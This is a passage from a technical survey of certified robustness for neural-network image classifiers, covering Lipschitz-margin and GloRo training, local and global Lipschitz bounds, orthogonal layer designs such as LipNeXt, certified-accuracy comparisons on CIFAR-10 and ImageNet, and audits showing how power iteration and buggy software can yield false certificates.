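Lipschitz-margin training loses about two percentage points of ordinary accuracy and more than doubles the accuracy at size 0.5. The two layer-by-layer methods do no better than weight decay. One reason is that they do nothing to widen the gap, and another is batch normalization, a common layer that rescales its inputs to a standard spread. If the penalty makes the weights ten times smaller, the next batch normalization layer makes its inputs ten times larger again. Lipschitz-margin training accounts for this effect by including the scaling of these layers in L.

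The median certificate was only about 0.029, equivalent to changing 54 of the image's 3,072 colour values by one brightness level out of 255. Yet more than half the images withstood the attack at 0.5, 17 times that distance. The attack used 100 steps and no restarts, so a better one would probably succeed at smaller distances and narrow the gap. With c = 0.1 and a change to one type of layer, the median certificate rose above 0.08, but ordinary accuracy fell to 86%.

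### GloRo and the abstention class

Leino and colleagues' GloRo networks (2021) leave the original scores alone and add one more output, an abstention class. Brau and colleagues give its score as

F_⊥(x) = max_{j≠y} F_j(x) + √2εL,

where y is the class with the highest score and ε is the radius to certify. Training applies the usual cross-entropy to all the outputs, including the new one. Since abstaining is never the correct answer for a training image, training lowers F_⊥ relative to the true class.

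For the scores 5, 3 and 1 with L = 2, the abstention score at ε = 0.5 is 3 + 1.41 = 4.41. The first class still has the highest score, so the network certifies its prediction at this radius. At ε = 1 the abstention score is 5.83, and the network abstains. GloRo certifies by the same rule as Lipschitz-margin training, and the losses at ε = 0.5 are similar, 0.54 for GloRo and 0.49 for Lipschitz-margin training. The losses differ more when several classes are behind the top class by about the same amount, because Lipschitz-margin training raises all of their scores, while GloRo adds only one raised score. The abstention score can also be computed without a label, so the network can abstain on new images.

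As in Lipschitz-margin training, L is a global upper bound, so training with this loss optimises a guarantee, provided the program computes L correctly. Researchers later found errors in GloRo's published software that could make its certificates false.

According to Brau and colleagues, later losses mostly change which images and rival classes receive the most weight. EMMA adjusts the required margin to the rival class that is close to the image. The loss used to train BRONet, one of the networks in the earlier comparison of certificates and attacks, puts less weight on images whose margin is already well above the target. Prach and Lampert divide the scores by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. A network with a fixed Lipschitz constant cannot freely increase its scores, so the temperature determines how wide the gap between scores must be before the loss becomes small. A high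 temperature produces more certificates at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy more.

### Training with a local bound

A global bound has to hold even for inputs that look nothing like images, so training against it can restrict the network more than necessary. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compute a separate bound for the ball of radius ε around each training image.

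Bound propagation finds ReLUs that stay off throughout the ball. Deleting each one's row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it leaves smaller matrices, and the product of their spectral norms is the local Lipschitz bound. Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the local bound is at most the global one.

The two matrices diag(10, 1) and diag(1, 10), with ReLUs in between, had a product bound of 100. If the second hidden unit is off throughout a ball, the remaining parts of the first and second matrices have norms 10 and 1, so the local bound is 10, which is exact.

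An ordinary ReLU is constant only for negative inputs. Huang and colleagues also give each unit an upper limit, learned during training, above which its output is constant. An additional penalty pushes units into one of the two constant ranges. The calculation can then omit more than 45% of the rows and columns.

The local bound raises certified accuracy more when the network is also trained with it. Huang and colleagues applied the local bound to a CIFAR-10 network that an earlier method, BCP, had trained with a global constant. Certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%. When they trained the same architecture with the local bound, certified accuracy reached 54.3%, and ordinary accuracy rose from 65.7% to 70.7%. The gain in certified accuracy also requires the local bound at certification, since the global bound certifies only 51.0% of the images for the new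 network.

#### What happens when the estimated norms are too low

The local bound changes from image to image, so the power iteration cannot continue from a single vector. One can store a vector for each image and layer, which takes a lot of memory, or start from a random vector every time. Huang and colleagues compared these options on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages of test images, for perturbations of size 36/255.

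| Power iteration during training | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, 2 steps | 76.7 | 69.0 | 0.5 |
| Random start, 5 steps | 73.7 | 66.8 | 46.0 |
| Random start, 10 steps | 72.0 | 65.8 | 51.6 |
| Stored vector, 2 steps | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |

Two steps of the iteration from a random start usually underestimate the norm. Training then lowers the estimate without lowering the actual norm, and almost no image receives a certificate when one computes the norms properly afterwards. In the second-to-last layer, the iteration needed 137 steps on average to converge.

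Accuracy under attack is highest in the first row, where certified accuracy is lowest, so it does not reveal the problem. The networks in that row may be just as robust as the others, or PGD may be missing their adversarial examples. The experiment shows that one implementation detail can make a method designed to optimise a guarantee optimise an estimate instead.

### A lower bound on the distance as the penalty

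Cross-entropy rewards a large gap but has little effect once the gap is wide. Even with altered scores, it does not directly optimise the distance to the decision boundary. Elsayed and colleagues trained with the first-order estimate of this distance, but the estimate could be far above the true radius. A 2023 method by Xu and colleagues approximates the nearest boundary point more carefully through repeated linearisation, but it still does not give a provable lower bound.

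Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, use the certificate itself as the target. For an image of class y, it is the smallest of the ratios

r_i = (f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / L_yi

over all rivals i, where L_yi is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of that particular gap. The minimum depends on one rival at a time and has kinks where the closest rival changes. They replace it with a smooth version,

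R_soft = −(1/t) log Σ_i e^(−t r_i),

which involves every rival. It is never larger than the smallest ratio, and at most log(K − 1)/t smaller. With two rivals whose ratios are 0.5 and 0.6 and with t = 10, R_soft is 0.47.

The training loss is the cross-entropy plus a penalty that falls as R_soft grows. The penalty applies only to images that the network classifies correctly, because a larger radius around a wrong prediction is not useful. If the constants are valid upper bounds, a positive R_soft is a certified radius, so increasing it during training increases the guaranteed distance for that image. The guarantee again depends on accurate spectral norms.

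#### How much the tighter constants contribute

A loose L_yi would make this penalty flatten the network more than necessary. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore developed LipLT, the method that splits each ReLU into a linear part and a smaller nonlinear one, and applied it to the gap between the scores of each pair of classes. For a network with many layers, LipLT requires many more matrix norms than the product bound, but a graphics card can compute many of them at once.

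They measured the effect on a network they had trained on MNIST, averaging over all pairs of classes.

| Constant for the gap | Product bound | LipLT |
|---|---|---|
| From the whole network, √2L | 2,760 | 420 |
| For each pair directly | 266 | 64 |

Together, the two changes lower the average constant by a factor of 43. With the pairwise LipLT constants, the network classified 63.4% of the test images correctly with a certificate of at least 1.58. With the product bound, the same network achieved this for barely 1% of the images. Training had made the network easy to certify with LipLT, but not with the looser product bound.

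The next table compares training methods on CIFAR-10 for networks with six convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and ReLU activations, again at a radius of 36/255. Fazlyab and colleagues report the last row, and Huang and colleagues report the others.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 63.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 |
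| GloRo | 70.7 | 63.8 | 49.3 |
| GloRo loss with local bound | 76.4 | 69.2 | 51.3 |
| BCP loss with local bound | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |
| Boundary-distance penalty with LipLT | 74.8 | 72.3 | 64.2 |

Every method that trains against a bound loses at least 11 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, and the better ones gain far more certified accuracy in return. The method in the last row has the best certified accuracy by almost ten points. It also has the smallest gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, about 8 points, so much of its robustness is provable. But Fazlyab and colleagues changed both the loss and the method for computing the constants, so the table does not show how much each contributed. Replacing whole-network product bounds with pairwise LipLT constants lowers the average constant on their CIFAR-10 network from 140 to 11, which suggests that the tighter constants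 account for a good part of the gain.

The method performed less well on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It certified 18.0% of the images at the same radius, compared with 20.7% for local bounds with the BCP loss, and its ordinary accuracy was 24.0%, compared with 30.8%. With 200 classes there are 19,900 pairs of classes, and Fazlyab and colleagues list as limitations the amount of computation needed to find so many constants during training and the fact that these constants are still global.

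## Networks designed to have a tight bound

Better algorithms give a smaller bound for an existing network. One can also design the layers so that the simplest bound, the product of their Lipschitz constants, is accurate. Most such designs use 1-Lipschitz layers, which never increase the distance between two inputs, so the product bound stays at 1 throughout training. In the 2-norm, the certified radius is then the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2, which can be computed with a single evaluation of the network.

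Making every layer 1-Lipschitz does not by itself make the product bound tight. The matrices diag(10, 1) and diag(1, 10) have a product bound of 100 and a true constant of 10. Dividing each by its spectral norm gives diag(1, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 1), which are both 1-Lipschitz. Their product bound is 1, but their product multiplies every vector by 0.1, so the bound is still ten times too large. The division shrinks the gap between class scores and the bound by the same factor of 100, so the certificates are unchanged.

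Orthogonal matrices avoid this excess because they preserve length, but a ReLU discards part of a vector when it sets negative coordinates to zero. Many designs therefore use MinMax as the activation function, which sorts the coordinates in pairs and only changes their order. In a stack of square orthogonal layers with MinMax between them, a tiny change to any input keeps its full length until the last layer. If w_c and w_j are the last layer's weights for two classes, the gradient of the gap between their scores has length ‖w_c − w_j‖₂ wherever it exists. The last-layer formula of Tsuzuku and colleagues then divides by the gap's exact Lipschitz constant, which is the same on every ball. Real networks also contain layers that reduce the number of coordinates, and these can shorten some changes.

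A tight bound also helps accuracy. Wang, Prakriya and Jha warn in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* that training with a loose estimate of the Lipschitz constant strongly restricts the network and can significantly lower its accuracy.

### Keeping the weight matrices orthogonal

Brau and colleagues classify designs by whether they impose the constraint in the loss, the layer or the optimiser. Parseval networks impose it in the loss. For each weight matrix W, they add a penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖_F², the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which is zero only if the columns of W have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty turns each singular value s of W into s(3 − s²)/2. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

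During training, however, the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few corrections after each update, so the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal. If each of 30 layers had a spectral norm of 1.01, the product of the norms would be 1.35, and a certificate that assumed a constant of 1 could be 35% too large. One still has to compute the norms when using a soft penalty.

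A parameterised layer satisfies the constraint exactly, at least in exact arithmetic. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into the weight matrix W. One such formula first computes A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. It then takes the matrix exponential

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Transposing W gives exp(−A), which is the inverse of exp(A). So WᵀW = I for every θ.

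Suppose θ has the rows (3, 0.2) and (0.7, 1). The diagonal cancels in A = θ − θᵀ, which has the rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0). Its exponential W is a rotation by 0.5 radians, with the rows (0.878, −0.479) and (0.479, 0.878). W remains a rotation however gradient descent changes θ.

Software has to cut off the exponential's series. Stopping after A²/2 gives the rows (0.875, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.875), which lengthen every vector by 0.8%. The exponential also cannot produce reflections, only rotations. The Cayley transform, (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹, replaces the series with a matrix inverse, but Luo and colleagues point out that it cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, such as a half-turn. The layers in BRONet use I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, where θ has fewer columns than rows. This matrix reverses every direction spanned by the columns of θ and leaves the directions at right angles to them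 unchanged.

Convolutions are harder to constrain because they apply one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image. A Fourier transform splits a convolution that wraps around at the edges into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and one can make each matrix orthogonal. But each such layer then needs a transform and its inverse. According to *Orthogonium* (2026), many published methods also cover only basic convolutions. The paper presents a software library that adds versions with strides, dilation and grouping.

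The third approach updates W directly and keeps it orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step would not. Starting from the identity matrix, a step of 0.1 towards a rotation gives the matrix with rows (1, −0.1) and (0.1, 1), which lengthens every vector by 0.5%. The optimiser instead removes the part of the gradient that points off the set of orthogonal matrices and multiplies W by the exponential of the remaining skew-symmetric step, which in this example gives an exact rotation by 0.1 radians. The exponential is now part of the update rather than the network, so training need not differentiate through it.

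Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use this method in *LipNeXt* for networks with up to two billion parameters. Their steps are small, so a few terms of the series are enough. For the smallest steps they stop after A²/2, and the resulting matrix lengthens a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. These errors accumulate, so after each pass through the data they replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

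Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update for convolution kernels, and LipNeXt doesn't use convolutions. At every position in the image, it rotates the list of features with an orthogonal matrix. It then shifts one sixteenth of the features one position in each of the four directions, and rotates back. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length. Without the shifts, the network could not combine information from different positions, and its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85.0% to 62.2%.

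Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about single-channel convolutions that wrap around at the edges. It states that such a convolution preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. This is true when the image is at least about twice as wide as the kernel. To preserve length, a kernel must be at right angles to every shifted copy of itself. If it had several non-zero weights, some shift would make only the first and last of them overlap. Their product is not zero, so the kernel would not be at right angles to that copy. The theorem fails on very small images. For example, on three pixels arranged in a circle, the weights (1/3, −2/3, −2/3) also preserve length.

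### One image and two networks

The ordinary ResNet-56 in the comparison by Brau and colleagues had a gap of 10.2 at a CIFAR-10 image, and the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same image, so its gap there must be about √2 × 0.24 = 0.34. That is one thirtieth of the ResNet's gap, yet the certified radius is more than three times the distance at which the ResNet's decision changes. The ResNet's gap falls by an average of about 146 per unit of distance in that direction, while the 1-Lipschitz network's gap can never fall by more than 1.41 per unit. These figures come from a single image chosen as an illustration, so they may not be typical.

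### Signed distance classifiers

Even an exact Lipschitz constant gives a certificate smaller than the true robustness radius if the gap does not fall at the rate the constant allows all the way to the boundary. Signed distance classifiers, which are two-class classifiers whose score equals the distance to the boundary, avoid this underestimate.

Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the origin and the input is (0.3, 0.4), which is 0.5 from the origin and so 0.5 from the boundary. The scores 1 − ‖x‖₂ and 1 − ‖x‖₂² have the same sign everywhere, so they classify every input identically, but only the first is the signed distance to the boundary.

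| Score | Value at the input | First-order estimate | Best local certificate | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ‖x‖₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 − ‖x‖₂² | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

With the squared score, the estimate is too high and the certificate too low, because the score's slope grows from 1 at the input to 2 at the boundary. With the signed distance, the estimate and the certificate both equal the true radius.

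The signed distance to a decision boundary gives the largest certificates of any 1-Lipschitz score with that boundary, because such a score is zero at the boundary and cannot grow faster than the distance. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) use this to describe the ideal 1-Lipschitz classifier, which is the signed distance to the most accurate boundary. It has the largest certificates of any 1-Lipschitz classifier with the highest possible accuracy. Its gradient lies along the line to the nearest boundary point, so an attack needs only one step. Nobody can construct this classifier for real data, because that would require knowing the most accurate boundary in advance.

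A gradient of length 1 almost everywhere is not enough to make the score a distance. Brau and colleagues also require the score to be smooth, at least near the boundary, and networks with MinMax units have kinks. Suppose a gap starts at 1, falls to 0.5, rises back to 1 and then falls to zero, always with a slope of size 1. The certificate is 1, but the boundary is at a distance of 2. Such changes of direction may partly explain why the attack distances for BRONet-M were about twice its certificates.

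### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing currently give the best certified results for 2-norm perturbations, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The table shows figures that Hu and colleagues collected for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. Its last three columns give certified accuracy in percent at each 2-norm radius. The Cayley network dates from 2021. AOL, from 2022, rescales each weight matrix to a spectral norm of at most 1 without forcing it to be orthogonal. BRONet comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, and the version in the table is different from the BRONet-M tested against attacks.

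| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
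| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

When neither network is trained on generated images, LipNeXt has higher certified accuracy than BRONet at nearly the same size, by 0.6 points at the smallest radius and 3.4 at the largest. Generated images make a bigger difference, raising BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at the smallest radius and 12.0 at the largest. Without them, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt improves its certified accuracy at 36/255 but lowers it at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. AOL has the best result at 108/255 among the networks trained without generated images, but its ordinary accuracy is ten points lower than BRONet's.

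The largest LipNeXt has an ordinary accuracy of 92.7%, only about two points below that of the standard network in Salvatore and colleagues' experiments. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 is 81.7%, which is higher than BRONet-M's 76.1% accuracy under attack at the same radius and in the same norm. LipNeXt is therefore certainly more robust than BRONet-M at that radius, because no attack of that size can reduce its accuracy below 81.7%.

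These radii are small. A perturbation with a 2-norm of 36/255, or about 0.14, can change all of an image's 3,072 colour values at once by only about two thirds of one brightness level each. The usual infinity-norm limit of 8/255 allows perturbations with a 2-norm more than twelve times as large, so the figures in the table give no guarantee at that limit.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Lipschitz networks do considerably worse on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger images. Hu and colleagues report results at two 2-norm radii, with separate networks trained for each. LiResNet is an earlier design that penalises estimated Lipschitz constants during training. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

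| Network | Parameters | Trained for radius 36/255 | Trained for radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported |
| BRONet, generated images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

The improvement at radius 1 is large, from 14.2% to 22.4%. At 36/255, the two-billion-parameter network beats BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images. But when BRONet uses generated images, it comes within half a point of the larger network with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

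Randomized smoothing had already produced better results in 2019. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at a 2-norm radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at the much smaller radius of 36/255. Their ordinary accuracy of 67% was also higher. However, a Lipschitz certificate needs one evaluation of the network, where randomized smoothing needs 100,000, and it has no built-in probability of error. Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate below 0.1% is unacceptable in security-critical uses.

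Larger networks had higher certified accuracy in tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes at a radius of 1. With 32 layers, doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 features raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2%, and doubling it again raised it to 30.0%. Depth helped less. With a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers added 3.8 points, and going from 32 to 128 added 0.6. Accuracy was still rising with width, but each doubling of the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

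### The objection that such networks cannot represent enough

When 1-Lipschitz designs were still new, Huster, Chiang and Chadha argued in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) that Lipschitz methods performed poorly because the networks they used could not represent the necessary functions. Their example is the absolute value, |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the infinity-norm, the first layer has norm 1 and the second has norm 2, so the product bound is 2 and the certificates are half as large as the true constant would allow.

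They proved that no other arrangement of ReLU layers does better. For a function of one variable, the proof adds the absolute values of all the changes in slope to the absolute values of the slopes at the far left and far right. For a straight line of slope w, this total is 2|w|. Applying a ReLU cannot increase it. The total for a weighted sum of functions is at most the sum of their totals, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, and the infinity-norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. A network with a product bound of k therefore has a total of at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at both ends, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. A zigzag whose slope alternates between 1 and −1 needs a bound that grows with the number of turns. With nine turns, the total is 20 and the bound is at least 10, although the true Lipschitz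 constant is 1.

Huster and colleagues extend the result to the 2-norm by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm is never larger than its infinity-norm. The assumption is false for the matrix with the single column (1, 1), whose infinity-norm is 1 and whose spectral norm is about 1.41. A similar limit still holds. Brau and colleagues report that Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) showed that norm-constrained ReLU layers cannot represent |x| while keeping its full slope.

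The theorem is an argument against using the product bound on chains of ReLU layers, not against small Lipschitz constants. Huster and colleagues show that strongly robust functions exist. In CIFAR-10, 95% of the images are at least 4.58 away in the 2-norm from the nearest image of another class, so some Lipschitz function could certify all of those images at a radius of 2.29. Huster and colleagues call for networks that can represent every Lipschitz function with a tight bound.

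### Sorting, rescaling and residual layers

Anil, Lucas and Grosse responded with GroupSort, which sorts the coordinates within small groups. With groups of two, it is the MinMax function. González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026), in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*, repeat the simplest example, which computes |x| by sorting the pair (x, −x) and keeping the larger number. Both layers have an infinity-norm of 1. The example also works with the 2-norm if the first layer produces (x/√2, −x/√2). Sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a last layer with the weights (1/√2, −1/√2) returns |x|. Both weight vectors have length 1, so the product bound is exact.

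Anil, Lucas and Grosse also proved that GroupSort networks with suitable constraints on each layer can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output arbitrarily closely on a closed and bounded region. For any two points, there is such a network that matches the target function at both, because the function's values there differ by no more than the distance between the points. The maximum or minimum of two such networks is also such a network, so the proof can combine the networks matched at different pairs of points into an approximation of the whole function.

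For 2-norm perturbations, the theorem as Béthune and colleagues state it requires each row of the first matrix to have length at most 1 and every later matrix to have an infinity-norm of at most 1. But people usually train networks whose matrices are all orthogonal, which is a different constraint, and Brau and colleagues caution that the result does not immediately carry over to these networks.

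It also doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size is enough. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) gives a construction for d inputs and error ε whose size grows like (2√d/ε) to the power d² − 1. González-Sanz and colleagues use far fewer parameters, about (1/ε)^d for functions with bounded first derivatives and (1/ε)^(d/2) for functions with bounded second derivatives. With 3,072 inputs, both parameter counts are still astronomically large. These guarantees cover every function in a broad class, and a good image classifier may be much easier to approximate.

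Béthune and colleagues give a simpler reply to the objection. Every ordinary network g has some Lipschitz constant L, and g/L is a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same decisions, so requiring a constant of 1 doesn't limit accuracy. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it got 99.96% of them right. But dividing by L also divides the gap by L, so the certificates can be tiny. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether a 1-Lipschitz network can be accurate and have large certificates at the same time.

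A third reply concerns ReLUs themselves. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual layers, which subtract a correction from their input:

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖₂².

Where no ReLU switches, the layer multiplies small changes in x by I − τWᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of τWᵀDW lie between 0 and 2, so those of I − τWᵀDW lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With a single input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|, which a chain of ReLU layers cannot represent with a bound of 1.

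Murari and colleagues prove that networks of such layers can also approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. Their first theorem leaves the first weight matrix unconstrained and requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, so one could not derive a certificate from its layers. Their second theorem avoids this problem by placing norm-constrained linear maps between the residual layers, and the network needs only a fixed width. A classifier with many classes needs several outputs. Brau and colleagues describe the question as open for that case, but Murari and colleagues state that their first result extends to it.

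### What training reaches

Together, these replies answer the claim that a network with a constant of 1 cannot represent a good classifier, but they give little evidence about whether training will find one. The best certified accuracy in the CIFAR-10 table at a radius of 0.42 is 55.8%, although a function exists that certifies 95% of the images at a radius of 2.29.

Part of the difficulty comes from the loss. Suppose two images of different classes are 0.5 apart. A two-class 1-Lipschitz score can differ by at most 0.5 between them, for example 0.25 at one and −0.25 at the other. The usual cross-entropy is then 0.58 for each image, only slightly better than the 0.69 from a score of zero everywhere. Training may therefore fail to separate such pairs and instead widen the gap between other images. Multiplying the scores by 100 before computing the loss brings it almost to zero for both images,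 so separating them lowers the loss much more. After tuning this factor, Béthune and colleagues reached an ordinary accuracy of 88.2% on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network, but a larger factor also gives smaller certificates.

Wang and colleagues cite work by Bubeck and Sellke showing that a network needs much greater capacity to combine high accuracy with a small Lipschitz constant. The gains from widening LipNeXt fit this result.

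The amount of data is another limit. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a problem in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data. They also find that real images contain weak patterns that help an ordinary classifier but not a robust one. If two classes differ only by a faint pattern with a 2-norm of 0.1, an attacker with a budget of 0.14 can replace one pattern with the other, so a classifier that must be robust at that radius has to learn something else.

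Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and other datasets suggest that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance. Brau and colleagues summarize the CIFAR-10 result as a gain of about 5% in certified accuracy for each doubling of the training set. At that rate, a gain of 20% requires sixteen times as much data. Generated images have provided some of this data with little effort.

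### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models and many image models, rely on attention layers. An attention layer receives a list of vectors called tokens and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between tokens. Because the input is multiplied by itself in these products, the layer becomes steeper as its input grows.

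For example, the layer's input can be three one-dimensional tokens, u, s and −s, with all the layer's own weights set to 1. At u = 0, the softmax weights are equal, and the first output changes with u at a rate of (1 + 2s²)/3. This rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. It grows without limit as s grows, so the layer has no global Lipschitz constant and the product bound does not exist. A constant does exist on a bounded set of inputs, but it may be very large.

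Changing the attention layer can restore a bound. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that a rescaled form of attention is 1-Lipschitz if its queries, keys and values have norm 1. The queries and keys determine the weights with which the layer averages the values. For larger vectors, the bound grows with the norm of the values times the larger of the query and key norms, so vectors of norm 10 give a bound of 100. Other designs replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, but Brau and colleagues note that the resulting bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. They know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt avoids the problem by replacing attention with shifts.

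## Audits of certification software: when a certificate is false

The certificates described so far rest on theorems about real numbers, but both the certifier and the network are programs. Brau and colleagues report growing attention to this gap between theorem and program. A certifier can issue a false certificate, meaning a radius larger than the robustness radius, if it computes too small a Lipschitz bound, if its arithmetic rounds the radius up, or if the network's rounded outputs differ from the exact ones in the theorem.

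### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

The product bound needs the spectral norm of every weight matrix W, which most software estimates by power iteration. The program starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, rescaled to length 1. This turns v towards the direction that W lengthens most, and the length of Wv is the estimate. Because v has length 1, the length of Wv cannot exceed the spectral norm, so the estimate is too small until v settles in that direction.

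Suppose a linear network's hidden matrix is diag(10, 9) and the gap is the first hidden value, 10x₁. The gap is 1 at the input, so the true radius is 0.1. The certificate is 1 divided by the estimated norm. The table compares power iteration, started in the direction (1, 10), with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

| Steps | Power iteration: norm | Radius | Gram iteration: norm | Radius |
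|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.010 | 0.1110 | 13.454 | 0.0743 |
| 1 | 9.016 | 0.1109 | 11.344 | 0.0882 |
| 3 | 9.036 | 0.1107 | 10.107 | 0.0989 |
| 5 | 9.080 | 0.1101 | 10.0002 | just under 0.1 |
| 10 | 9.416 | 0.1062 | 10.0000 | just under 0.1 |
| 20 | 9.980 | 0.1002 | 10.0000 | just under 0.1 |

Every radius computed from power iteration is false. Waiting for the estimate to settle does not help. The first step changes it by only 0.06%, so a program that stops when the change falls below 0.1% would stop at 9.016, almost 10% too low. The errors also multiply across layers. With 20 layers like this one and five steps for each, the product of the estimates is too small by a factor of 6.9.

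Power iteration can converge far more slowly on large layers. *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) analyses a matrix with one largest eigenvalue and thousands of others just below it. For a network with 27 such layers of 65,536 inputs each, estimating the product over all layers to within 10% takes at least 1,000 steps per layer, and to within 1% at least 10,000. These counts are for the eigenvalue of WᵀW. The norm is its square root, so it needs about half as many steps, which is still far more than many published methods use. Such matrices may be common in practice, because training that penalises the estimate favours weights whose norm is underestimated, as happened when Huang and colleagues trained with two steps from a random start.

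### Adding a margin or bounding from above

One remedy is to add an error margin to the estimate. Tsuzuku and colleagues derive it from how much the estimate grew in the last step. Let R_k be the estimate of the squared norm after k steps, n the number of inputs to the layer, and Δ = n(R_k − R_{k−1}). They then use

R_k + (Δ + √(Δ(4R_k + Δ)))/2

as an upper bound on the squared norm. After two steps in the example, this raises the estimate of the norm from 9.02 to 9.25, which is still too low. The margin fails here because the starting vector is almost at right angles to the steepest direction. That is why a single random start gives such a weak guarantee, and why taking the largest result from 128 starts helps so much.

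*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) introduced Gram iteration as an alternative to power iteration that does not depend on a starting vector. It replaces W with WᵀW, then repeats this operation on the result. Each step squares the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is easy to compute and never smaller than the spectral norm. After n steps, the 2ⁿ-th root of the resulting matrix's Frobenius norm is therefore an upper bound on the spectral norm of W.

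In the example, one step gives diag(100, 81), whose Frobenius norm is 128.7, with square root 11.344. The bound tightens quickly because every step squares the ratio between the two entries, so the smaller one soon contributes almost nothing. A program that stops early still gets a valid certificate, though a smaller one. Each step multiplies whole matrices, which takes much more computation than multiplying a matrix by a vector, but certification needs the norms only once, after training.

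### The faults in GloRo's software

A correct algorithm can still be implemented incorrectly. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined Leino and colleagues' published reference implementation of GloRo. They found two bugs and a rounding error, and showed how an attacker could exploit each.

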